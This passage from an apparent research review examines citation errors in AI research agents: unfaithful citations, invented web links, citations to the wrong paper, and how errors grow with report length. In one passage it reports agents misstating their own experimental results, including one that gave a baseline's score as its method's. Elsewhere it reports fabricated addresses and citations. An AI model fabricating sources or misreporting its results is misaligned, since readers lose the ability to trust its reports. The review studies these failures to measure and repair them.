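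Answering and citing are probably not completely separate. When the researchers strengthened the same components on harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. They also say the signals for citing combine at the answer word, which is hard to reconcile with the answer playing only a weak role. They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell how many components the two processes share.

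Van Dort and Heuss call matching names a shallow shortcut, but their design can't distinguish it from a proper check of relevance. The relevant document was always the one that named Uganda, and any sound check would also look for that name. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test, because a model that relied only on the name would still cite it.

The Heath Ledger example suggests that containing names from the question isn't enough to get a passage cited when the model has several to choose from. The plot summary already contained "Batman" and "Joker", which are both in the question, but Qwen didn't cite it until it also contained words from the answer.

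### Stronger recall behind correct citations

A second study of the same Llama model complicates the idea that bad citations come from relying on memory. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had the model write reports of roughly 1,100 tokens from up to 15 documents. A larger model acting as judge marked 107 of the 572 citations they analysed (19%) as wrong.

The researchers measured activity in the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training, as the model wrote each citation number. These layers had a stronger effect on correct citations than on wrong ones. The same was true of a smaller Llama model. If wrong citations came mainly from relying on memory, we would expect the opposite.

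Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses its memory to confirm what it reads. Having a fact in memory may also make the right source easier for the model to recognise. But feed-forward layers do more than recall facts, so their activity is only a rough measure of memory. And the study measured whether citations were correct, not whether they were faithful.

### Whether the answer came from memory

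A citation that moves after planting doesn't show where the answer came from, but the answer didn't necessarily come from memory. Qwen may have read in the Ledger passage that he played the Joker, written its sentence, and then chosen a source to cite by matching words.

A rough comparison suggests that some of the moved citations belonged to claims the model had taken from a passage. Qwen2.5-7B kept a remembered date in 8.2% of cases in the substitution test, while its citation moved for 14.0% of claims on NQ in the planting test. The questions and prompts differ, so this comparison assumes that the rates hold more generally.

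Researchers could check this by combining the two tests. They would replace Ledger's name with another actor's throughout the passages, then plant words from the model's new answer in the plot summary. If the model named the substituted actor and cited the plot summary, it must have taken the answer from one passage and cited another.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more innocent explanation. The model was instructed to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain words from the answer. "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about the Joker is some evidence, though poor. They didn't check by hand how many of the moved citations this could explain.

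The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower than the attributable rate. It could be lower because a citation that moves may have been faithful before the researchers altered the passage. But a model that answers from memory may also keep its original citation because the original passage is still the best match, and the rate misses those cases.

*ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes one source at a time to see whether the answer or its citations change. This more directly tests whether a source affected the answer. But if two passages contain the same fact, removing the one the model used may change nothing.

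### From short answers to research reports

In the planting tests, the models read five short passages. Qwen's answers contained about 1.2 cited sentences on average for NQ and 3.0 for RAGTruth. A research agent chooses among many more pages, many of which share words with the claim. An agent that chose sources by matching words could therefore misattribute a claim it had not fabricated. For example, it might read in the utility's report that Eastmere's water use fell 12 percent, but cite an article about smart meters in Westhaven that mentions Eastmere in passing.

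RAGTruth had the longest answers and by far the lowest rate of moved citations, so long reports don't necessarily have more citations of this kind. But its passages also come from different kinds of pages, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the low rate.

The closest evidence from a leading model is Selvam and Ghosh's experiment with GPT-5.4, in which adding headings and lists to a page increased its citations. About half of the extra citations were for facts that a competing page also supported, and those facts appeared in the answers about as often as before. How a page presents its facts can therefore change which page is cited without changing the content of the report. But the experiment doesn't show which page the model relied on.

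The same experiment shows why the planting test would be harder to run on a commercial agent. When Selvam and Ghosh reran GPT-5.4 with nothing changed, it reversed its decision to cite or not cite a page in 15% of cases. This is about as large as the biggest effect Khan and Bhuyan found for the original Qwen model in their main test (14.8%). The control rate would no longer be zero, so researchers would have to run each version, with and without the planted words, several times.

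Some products also use a separate agent to add citations. Anthropic's Claude Research has one alongside its lead and search agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. If a citation agent receives only the finished text and the sources, it has no record of which page each claim came from.

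## Links to pages that never existed: an audit of 53,090 web addresses

Every citation in the planting test led to a passage that existed, but research agents also cite web addresses that lead nowhere. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 links from AI-written reports to see how many had stopped working and how many had probably never worked.

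### Telling a stale link from an invented one

When a program requests a page, the web server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". Rao and colleagues requested every link and counted it as dead if the server returned an error code or the connection failed. They did not count links that returned code 403 ("forbidden") as dead, because many academic publishers send it to automated visitors while showing the page to people.

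They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they called the link stale, because the page had once existed. If it had no copy, they called the link hallucinated, meaning that the system had probably invented it.

The reports answered the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench, which are in Chinese and English. The benchmark's creators had already collected reports from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues give results for ten of them:

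| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1, search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, search | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
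| GPT-4o mini, search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The ten systems' links add up to only 23,269, so the figure of 53,090 apparently covers every system in the collection. The researchers left out the other 13 because their data was missing or suspicious. For three of these, including Nvidia's AI-Q, the check labelled every link as invented. AI-Q does search the web, so a fault in the data seems more likely than Rao and colleagues' explanation that the three did no real searching.

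### One agent behind the average

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with web search. In their pooled data, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini's agent supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 research-agent links, so its results largely determine the 10.7% rate. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than the average search model's.

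The paper reports a probability below one in $10^{51}$ that such a gap would arise by chance. That calculation treats each link as an independent observation, so it shows only that these two sets of links differ. It is weak evidence about research agents in general, because the sample contains only two, one above the search models' average and one below it.

Comparisons within each company also give opposite results. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as a research agent, so the longer procedure seems to have increased fabrication in that product. OpenAI's research agent invented a smaller share than any of the company's four search models (5.4–8.8%), though it ran on a different model, o3. How a product handles links probably matters more than whether it is a research agent.

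The evidence is stronger when both kinds of dead link are counted together. Both research agents had a higher share of dead links than any search model, although the OpenAI search models have small samples and wide margins of error. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale. Some of those pages may have disappeared before the agent ran, while a search index still listed them. Others may have disappeared after the agent wrote its report but before the links were checked.

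### Whether more links mean worse links

Rao and colleagues also report that systems that cite more don't cite more reliably, and may do worse. Gemini's agent gave the most links per report, about 113, and invented the highest share of them. Among the other systems, however, those that gave more links invented a smaller share. The four that gave only three or four links per answer invented 5.4–8.8% of them, while the five that gave 6–41 invented 3.0–4.8%. All four low-volume systems are OpenAI search models, so this difference may be due more to the developer than to the number of links.

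Their other evidence comes from 168,021 links that three models collected while answering experts' questions in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 28.3, with 9.4% dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.7, with 4.2% dead. The researchers took these links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the records appear to list every page the search returned, whether or not the answer cited it. The dead links therefore reflect the search tools more than the way the models cite.

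Li and colleagues offer a better comparison in ReportBench, because they checked whether each cited statement matched its source:

| System | Sources per report | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 78.9% |
| o3 with search tools | 12.3 | 31.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 4.3 | 59.2% |

The number of sources cited is a poor guide to reliability. OpenAI's agent and o3 cited similar numbers of sources, but their match rates differed by 47 points, even though both use the same model. Gemini's agent cited three times as many sources as OpenAI's, and its match rate was only slightly lower.

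The number of links still matters to a reader, because a longer list at the same error rate contains more invented links. On average, Gemini's agent invented about 15 links per report (13.3% of 113), and OpenAI's agent invented one or two.

### Errors in both directions

The rates of invented links that Rao and colleagues report could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as invented. They concede this in a footnote but still call the rates conservative lower bounds, arguing that other choices, chiefly the exception for code 403, lower the rates by more. But when they later opened a sample of the 403 pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or merely blocked, so the exception leaves out almost no invented links.

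The main test also counted some working pages as dead. In the browser check, 34 of 65 pages with failed connections were live or blocked. The main test would have counted any such page as invented if it was missing from the archive.

The program that extracted addresses from the reports could also have caused false alarms. If it cut an address short or included a stray bracket, the damaged link would neither load nor appear in the archive. A tracking tag at the end of an address could also make the archive lookup fail. Errors like these might explain why, in the table, none of the four OpenAI search models' roughly 109 dead links was in the archive. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without relying on search results, but a model that recalls addresses from training should sometimes recall a real page that has since gone offline.

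Amani and colleagues ran a similar test on everyday chats, and their results give a rough idea of how often such tests raise false alarms. DeepSeek's logs attach citations only to search results, so the model can't have invented any of the recorded links. The test still labelled 132 of those 7,610 links (1.7%) as invented. For ChatGPT, it labelled 2.0% of the cited links from search results as invented, but only 1.0% of the other cited links. If Rao and colleagues' test has a similar false-alarm rate, about half or more of the 3.0–3.5% for the Claude models and OpenAI's agent could be false alarms, but most of Gemini's 13.3% would remain.

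The test misses some invented links, however, because many websites return a success code for pages that don't exist. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, nonexistent addresses on 1,507 sites. Of the sites that responded, 13.1% returned code 200, often with an error message or the homepage. If agents invent addresses on such sites as often as on others, the true rate for Gemini's agent would be about 15% instead of 13.3%. Because there are errors in both directions, the published rates are rough estimates, not lower bounds.

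### Writing an address instead of copying it

An agent that has just searched the web may still cite a page that doesn't exist, possibly because the model writes the address a fragment at a time, like the rest of its text. Suppose an agent opens the Eastmere utility's 2023 annual report, whose address ends in that year, and then cites the 2024 report. The model could change the year and produce a plausible address that the utility never used. This would be more likely if the agent's notes included the page's title but not its address. A single wrong character in a long address would also create a dead link.

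A system can prevent the model from making up addresses by having it write only a source number, which ordinary software replaces with the address from a record of retrieved pages. The link may still lead to the wrong page.

Rao and colleagues suggest that research agents may blend patterns from several retrieved addresses, and that OpenAI's agent may do better because it cites only pages it has visited. These explanations remain hypotheses, because outsiders can't see how either product generates its links.

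Li and colleagues found an example that fits the first explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had tools for searching and reading pages, stated that a system could accurately estimate the number of passengers on a bus from video images. It linked to a paper on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work. The address was a nine-digit number followed by a plausible title, but no such page existed. A model can compose a title from the subject of its sentence, but it has to copy the number exactly.

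### Checking the links while writing

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that a model can use to check its links. It classifies each link as live, dead but archived, likely hallucinated, or unknown. The model can then replace bad links and check again. On 435 questions, the reported share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

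The true rates after the repair are probably somewhat higher. For GPT-5.1, the paper's detailed results list 0.6% of links as dead but archived and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, a total of 2.4%. The tool also couldn't classify 10–20% of each model's links. In a browser check of 600 such links from before the repair, 11% were dead. If the same share held afterward, it would add one or two percentage points. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is also uncertain, because it is nearly twice the model's rate in the main test even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of failure as dead.

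The repair depends on the model acting on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links still didn't work.

A more serious limitation is that the tool checks whether a link loads, not whether the page supports the claim. If the link for the 12 percent figure fails, the model can find another page about smart meters that loads and attach it to the same sentence. If the new page doesn't contain the figure, the repair has only removed the broken link, the one error a reader would easily have noticed. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

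### Working links to the wrong paper

A citation can lead to a real record that doesn't support the claim, as *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) shows. Jeong gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases, then checked the 4,863 papers and clinical trials they cited. About 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) led to no record, but 15.9% of the citations that did lead to a record pointed to one that didn't support the claim. Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations.

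In one case, a model wrote that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine.

Two language models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the cited records supported the claims:

| Model tested | Identifiers that exist | Wrong paper, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong paper, Opus 4.7 as judge |
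|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The rates for GLM-5.1 come from only about 100 citations. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have rejected papers whose full text supported the claim. But when Jeong repeated the check with the full text of 149 papers, the rate was 16.1%. Non-experts who reviewed a sample by hand flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and no medical experts have checked the results yet.

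The way papers are numbered may help explain why so few identifiers failed. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, numbers its records more or less consecutively, so a mistyped or made-up number will often belong to another real paper. A check that only confirms the number exists would then miss an invented citation.

Existence checks can also wrongly classify real records as nonexistent. Jeong's first attempt overstated the number of nonexistent records more than tenfold because it counted a record as missing whenever a database temporarily refused a request.

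The benchmark's reference answers, which a language model wrote, had the same problem. Nearly all the PubMed numbers in them existed, but about 74% of the cited papers didn't support the claim, so Jeong didn't use those citations as a standard for scoring the models. Onweller and colleagues found a similar problem on the open web, where nearly all links worked but many of the pages didn't contain the facts attributed to them.

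### Invented links in newer models

The models in Rao and colleagues' ten-system comparison date from 2024 and 2025. The closest data for newer models come from Amani and colleagues, who gave the same 1,000 prompts to models released between February and May 2026. Their test flagged as invented 1 of the 534 links cited by GPT-5.3, 6 of the 4,406 cited by Grok 4.3 (0.1%) and 121 of the 6,790 cited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.8%). All of Claude's links came from search results, so the 121 flagged links may be false alarms or outdated results.

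These models were answering everyday prompts, not writing research reports. Sun and Peng's magnetism agent did well on this point, but it searches a literature database rather than the open web. No published audit appears to have repeated the link check on the commercial research agents of late 2026, so we don't know whether the 13.3% for Gemini's agent has fallen.

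## How errors grow with length and number of claims

At the same error rate, a report with more claims contains more wrong ones, and a longer list of links contains more invented ones. Writing a longer report may also raise the error rate.

### The number of errors, the error rate and the chance of a clean report

If a report contains $n$ claims and each has a probability $p$ of being wrong, then

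$$\text{expected errors}=n\,p,\qquad \text{chance of no errors}=(1-p)^n$$

The formula for the chance of no errors assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. The formula for the expected number of errors doesn't need this assumption.

With an error rate of 5% per claim, a report with 20 claims has one error on average and a 36% chance of having none. A report with 200 claims has ten errors on average and a 0.004% chance of having none. An audit that published only the error rate would give both reports the same score.

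Even a low error rate can produce many errors in a long research report. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports 7.2 correct claims per response and an error rate of 4.5% for GPT-5's thinking model, or about one error in every three responses. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), reports averaged about 1,800 words for Perplexity's research agent, 6,300 for ChatGPT's and 7,500 for Gemini's. If a 7,500-word report has 10 claims per 100 words, it contains 750 claims, and the same error rate would produce about 34 errors.

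A model's claims can become more accurate without many more of its responses being error-free. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

The software around a model can also affect how many claims it makes, and so how often a response contains a hallucinated one. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 230 real financial requests. It counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing the agent retrieved supported it and outside evidence refuted it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated a smaller share of its claims in a program called Pi (0.62%) than in one called WorkBuddy (0.92%). But it made 127 claims per response in Pi and only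 42 in WorkBuddy, so 42% of its Pi responses contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 27% of its WorkBuddy responses.

### When errors cluster

Errors in a report are often not independent. One outdated page can lead to several wrong claims, and an agent that finds nothing on a topic may invent most of a chapter. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it concentrates them in fewer reports. If half of all 200-claim reports had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 10%, the average would still be ten errors per report.

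The table tests the formula against the results in *AgenticFinBench*. It uses "unconfirmed" claims, meaning claims that nothing in the agent's record supports and that the auditor either refuted or could not verify. The predicted column applies the formula to each agent's average number of claims.

| Agent | Claims per response | Unconfirmed claims | Responses with at least one: predicted | Responses with at least one: observed |
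|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 32.1 | 1.38% | 36% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 46.2 | 2.50% | 69% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 56.0 | 3.69% | 88% | 48.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.9 | 4.25% | 96% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.1 | 6.67% | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Pi) | 126.8 | 1.98% | 92% | 66.5% |

Far more responses had no unconfirmed claims than the formula predicts. This is partly because responses vary in length, and short ones often have none. But length doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the quarter of Kimi K3's responses with the most claims, which must average at least 73 claims each, 81% contained an unconfirmed claim. If errors were independent, more than 90% would. Much of the rest of the gap is probably because errors cluster in certain questions. In each of the 18 combinations, the 10% of questions with the most unconfirmed claims accounted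 for 38–93% of all unconfirmed claims.

A reader who finds one error therefore has reason to distrust the rest of the report more than its average error rate would suggest.

### Asking for longer answers

To test whether length raises the error rate, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts differed only in the length they requested, from about 100 to about 500 words.

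A program split each answer into single facts and looked for support for each fact on a Wikipedia page. If it found none, it ran a Google search, and if that also turned up no support, it counted the fact as an error. On 786 facts from biographies, the program agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

In the biographies, the share of correct facts (precision) fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

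The checking method may exaggerate the decline. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and a single search is more likely to miss the evidence for these even when they are true. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may not cover specialised knowledge.

### Why longer biographies were less accurate

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. One was that early errors lead to later ones. A fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the fact just before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared beyond the next fact. They also put an error into the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the remaining sentences was 91.2% after the false opening and 90.8% after the original, so the planted error did not lead to more errors.

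Another explanation was that the model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. Zhao and colleagues asked for a section on the person's early life followed by 200 words on their career. When the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section barely changed (92.5% and 92.3%). It didn't fall after a longer section on personal life either. However, a research agent may have hundreds of times as much text in its context.

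The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write 800 words about the same person in two ways. In the first, it wrote one 400-word text on early life and another on career. In the second, it wrote two texts that each had 200 words on early life and 200 on career. Precision was 86.0% when each text stayed on one topic and 88.3% when each covered both. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains, of up to 2.9 percentage points.

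The texts were equally long in both conditions, so length alone can't explain the difference. With only 200 words per topic, GPT-4o could use the facts it recalled most reliably and repeat them in the second text. With 400 words on one topic, it also had to use facts it recalled less reliably.

For example, GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he was chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it dated the appointment to 2009, which the researchers marked as wrong.

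The tests supported only one of the three explanations, that GPT-4o runs out of well-known facts about a person. This evidence is indirect because nobody can list what GPT-4o knows about each person. The researchers also tested no other model.

### More claims and a higher error rate together

The biography results can be combined with the formula for expected errors. Assume 10 claims per 100 words at every length:

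| Length | Claims | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 10 | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 500 words | 50 | 9.5% | 4.75 |

The expected number of errors becomes 8.6 times as large, because there are 5 times as many claims and the error rate is about 1.7 times as high. A different number of claims per 100 words would change the totals but not these ratios, as long as it was the same at both lengths. For the non-biographical subjects, there are also 5 times as many claims, and the error rate is 1.6 times as high.

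Most of the growth in errors would therefore occur even if length did not affect accuracy. If errors were independent, the chance of an error-free biography would fall from 57% to under 1%. The true chance at 500 words is probably higher, because biographies of famous people are likely to contain fewer errors than those of obscure people.

### Longer answers from supplied sources

GPT-4o wrote these texts from memory, so the result may not apply to research agents, which can search for more facts when they run out. But an agent may be in the same position as GPT-4o if it has used all the relevant facts in the pages it found and still has 2,000 words to write.

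The closest test with sources is an experiment by Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. They kept the retrieved passages the same for each of 50 questions and changed only the instruction about how to answer:

| Instruction | Average length (tokens) | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 82.3% |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 86.2% |
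| In detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 64.4% |

The detailed answers had by far the lowest share of supported claims, but the shortest answers did not have the highest. The researchers say short answers did better because they had fewer claims to check. Having fewer claims could explain a smaller number of errors, but it would not by itself raise the share of claims that are supported. The researchers also report that the detailed answers score highest after a statistical adjustment for length. Since the experiment varied length, this adjustment removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

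The instruction for detailed answers changed the length and also asked for supporting facts. Most of the questions needed only a word or phrase as an answer, so the model may have gone beyond the passages because they contained little else that was relevant.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the wording of the instruction can outweigh the effect of length. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to say when the passages were insufficient. In the resulting answers, 77% of claims were supported, compared with 61% in the shorter, one-sentence answers to the same questions.

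### Report length in research agents

The available figures compare reports whose length the research agent chose. No published study appears to have varied length while keeping the sources and everything else the same.

*AgenticFinBench* sorted Kimi K3's responses into four groups by number of claims. From the group with the fewest claims to the group with the most, the share of responses containing an unconfirmed claim rose from 43% to 81%, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. For this agent, longer responses were more likely to contain an unconfirmed claim because they made more claims.

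The groups contain different questions, so length could still affect the rate. Kimi K3 may have written more when it found more evidence, which would keep the rate down. Harder questions can have the opposite effect, by causing both longer answers and more errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small models on short questions and found that answer length predicted errors about as well as much more elaborate detection methods.

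Onweller and colleagues' search-depth experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the reports may have changed in detail as well as length.

### Errors near the end

If length itself causes errors, they should become more common towards the end of a text. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, 2025) had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with long summaries up to 30% of the original's length. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used a small entailment model to score each part from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it.

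In Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of the 8,000-token documents, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to do worse near the end, and the decline was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. Mistral-7B usually showed no such decline. The length of the original document made little difference.

The scoring method could have produced some of this pattern. It compares each claim with one piece of the document at a time, so it gives a low score to a claim that correctly combines several pieces. Models may write more such claims in their conclusions. Human-written summaries of news articles didn't have the same drop at the end, but people may end their summaries differently.

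Yang and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their own text and less to the source as they write. The evidence is a correlation, based largely on a contrast between Llama and Mistral. They also had Llama summarise sections of a document separately and then merge the results. The score for the last part rose from 0.64 to 0.75, which fits their explanation but could also come from giving the model less text to summarise at a time.

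*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for the same facts either one at a time or together in a longer answer. These models, too, answered from memory. Almost all were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time, and in the longer answers, accuracy fell steadily from the first fact requested to the last. Running out of well-known facts can't easily explain this result, because the prompts fixed the facts in advance and the models couldn't start with the ones they knew best. Unless the later facts were also harder, having to supply several at once must have reduced accuracy.

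Comparable measurements for research agents seem to be missing. DeepHalluBench recorded when errors occurred during a run rather than where they appeared in the finished report.

### Dense writing and specific details

Claim density, the number of checkable claims per hundred words, can vary widely between reports of the same length. "Many households reduced their water use" contains one loose claim. "Household water use in Eastmere fell 12 percent in the two years after the town installed smart meters" adds a place, an amount and a period, any of which could be wrong. If a sentence has four details, each right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, all four are right only 89% of the time ($0.97^4$).

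An agent can make fewer errors by writing vaguely, but this makes the report less useful. It can also lower its error rate by adding safe background facts. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes responses that got the most important claim wrong. Their precision started low and rose as more correct claims followed. A report that gets the Eastmere figure wrong and adds 19 correct facts about water meters has a precision of 95%, even though it gives the wrong answer to a user who asked about Eastmere.

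No published study appears to have directly tested whether research agents get numbers, dates and names wrong more often than general statements in their reports. In *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions about financial filings, only about 2% of the numerical claims scored had the wrong value, while about 12% had an error in what the number referred to, such as the wrong company or scope.

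*Beyond fabrication* (2026) found the same pattern in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers that people examined, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and the other six appeared nowhere in the agents' files. In one case, an agent reported the comparison version's score as the score of its proposed method. Checking only that the number appears in the source would not catch this error.

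These agents worked from filings and experiment logs, and they might invent more numbers if they used the open web. But the results suggest that a dense report is risky partly because the agent has to match more numbers to the right subjects, which is also the difficulty in merging several documents.

### Whether reports should be shorter

A shorter report has fewer errors, but it also leaves out correct information. In the biography example, cutting the text from 500 words to 100 removes 4.2 expected errors and 35.8 correct claims, or about 8.5 correct claims for every error. That may suit a reader who needs a few reliable facts, but not one who wants a thorough survey.

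Longer reports mostly score higher on benchmarks. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports met more of the graders' criteria. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades reports against criteria drawn from experts' reports, reports twice as long scored about four to six points higher, depending on the judge. Agents that read more pages also tended to write more, so the extra length may not have caused the higher scores. A developer who trains an agent to score well on such tests still has a reason to make its reports longer.

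Omissions can also be serious errors. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on start-ups for investors. Reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports, an average of only 12 per report, and found 84.2% of them fully supported, but 14 of the reports still needed correcting. They also found nine important issues that the reports had not mentioned. Checking only the claims in a report would not reveal any of these omissions.

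*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) suggests that the best length may lie within a specific range. The experiments with GPT-4o and with fixed passages suggest that this range would differ between questions, because the risk of error depends on how much evidence the agent has for the length it must fill. Even 500 words could be too many if the agent has found only one short press release, but a 6,000-word report could be safe with enough material.

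Researchers could test this by saving the pages from a set of research runs, having the agent write reports of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 words from them, and then repeating the test with half of the relevant pages removed. If errors come from a shortage of evidence, the error rate should start to rise at a shorter length when the agent has fewer pages. If they come from length itself, removing pages should make little difference to how fast the rate rises. In the meantime, deleting claims that have no source is a better remedy than a word limit, because a limit can remove well-supported claims and keep invented ones.

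## Copying passages first and writing second: repairs as tests of the causes

If a suspected cause is real, removing it should reduce the kind of error it produces. A repair can therefore test the cause, as long as it changes little else. Suppose giving the writer fewer pages reduced the number of wrong links but left invented figures as common as before. Crowding would then explain the wrong links, but the invented figures would need another explanation.

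Extract-then-write is a messier experiment because it affects several suspected causes at once, so an overall improvement wouldn't tell us which of them mattered. But the causes lead us to expect different changes when an agent must copy passages first and write only from them:

| Suspected cause | Expected effect of copying passages first |
|---|---|
| False pages | None, because the agent copies the false statement accurately and cites it correctly |
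| Unread pages | Fewer errors if the agent has to open a page to copy from it, but no change if it can copy from search snippets |
| Too much material | Fewer wrong links and overlooked facts during writing, though the agent still has to select passages from all the pages |
| Merged documents | Little change where a sentence combines two passages |
| Remembered answers | Fewer claims without a source, if the model keeps to the passages |
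| Citations chosen after the claim | Far fewer misattributed claims, because the source comes with the passage |
| Web addresses written by the model | Almost no invented links, because software copies the address |
| Length | Fewer invented claims if the agent stops when its passages run out, but not if it still has to fill 6,000 words |

No study appears to have tested the whole list, but several have tested parts of it.

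### From a page to a cited sentence

Suppose the agent has opened the annual report of Eastmere's water utility and the study of apartment residents in Westhaven. In its strictest form, the procedure has six steps:

1. The model reads both documents and selects what bears on the question.
2. It copies three passages. From the annual report it copies "Household use fell 12 percent in the two years after we installed smart meters" and "Apartment use fell 21 percent". From the study it copies "Use among apartment residents fell 3 percent".
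3. Software searches each document for the exact words. It can't find the 21 percent passage in the annual report, so it deletes it. It stores the other two with the addresses of their pages.
4. The model plans the text by deciding which passages belong in the same sentence. Here, each gets its own.
5. The model receives the first passage and writes, "Household water use in Eastmere fell 12 percent in the two years after the town installed smart meters."
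6. Software attaches the stored address to the sentence, and the agent repeats the last two steps for the Westhaven passage.

The word-for-word check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether the finished sentence matches the passage it cites. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that tests this in two ways. Software compares exact claims, such as an amount of money, with the value in the source. A separate model, given only the claim and the cited passage, checks claims that need interpretation.

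### The original experiment

The procedure comes from Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*. They had Google's Gemini answer questions from supplied documents and summarise groups of articles. In the comparison method, Gemini cited whole documents as it wrote. People then judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence:

| | Questions: citing while writing | Questions: passages first | Summaries: citing while writing | Summaries: passages first |
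|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported sentences | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Cited text per sentence (tokens) | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Time to check the citations | 59 s | 35 s | 47 s | 22 s |

Copying passages first roughly halved the share of unsupported sentences in the answers but nearly doubled it in the summaries. We would expect this if merging documents causes errors, because a summary of several articles has to combine them.

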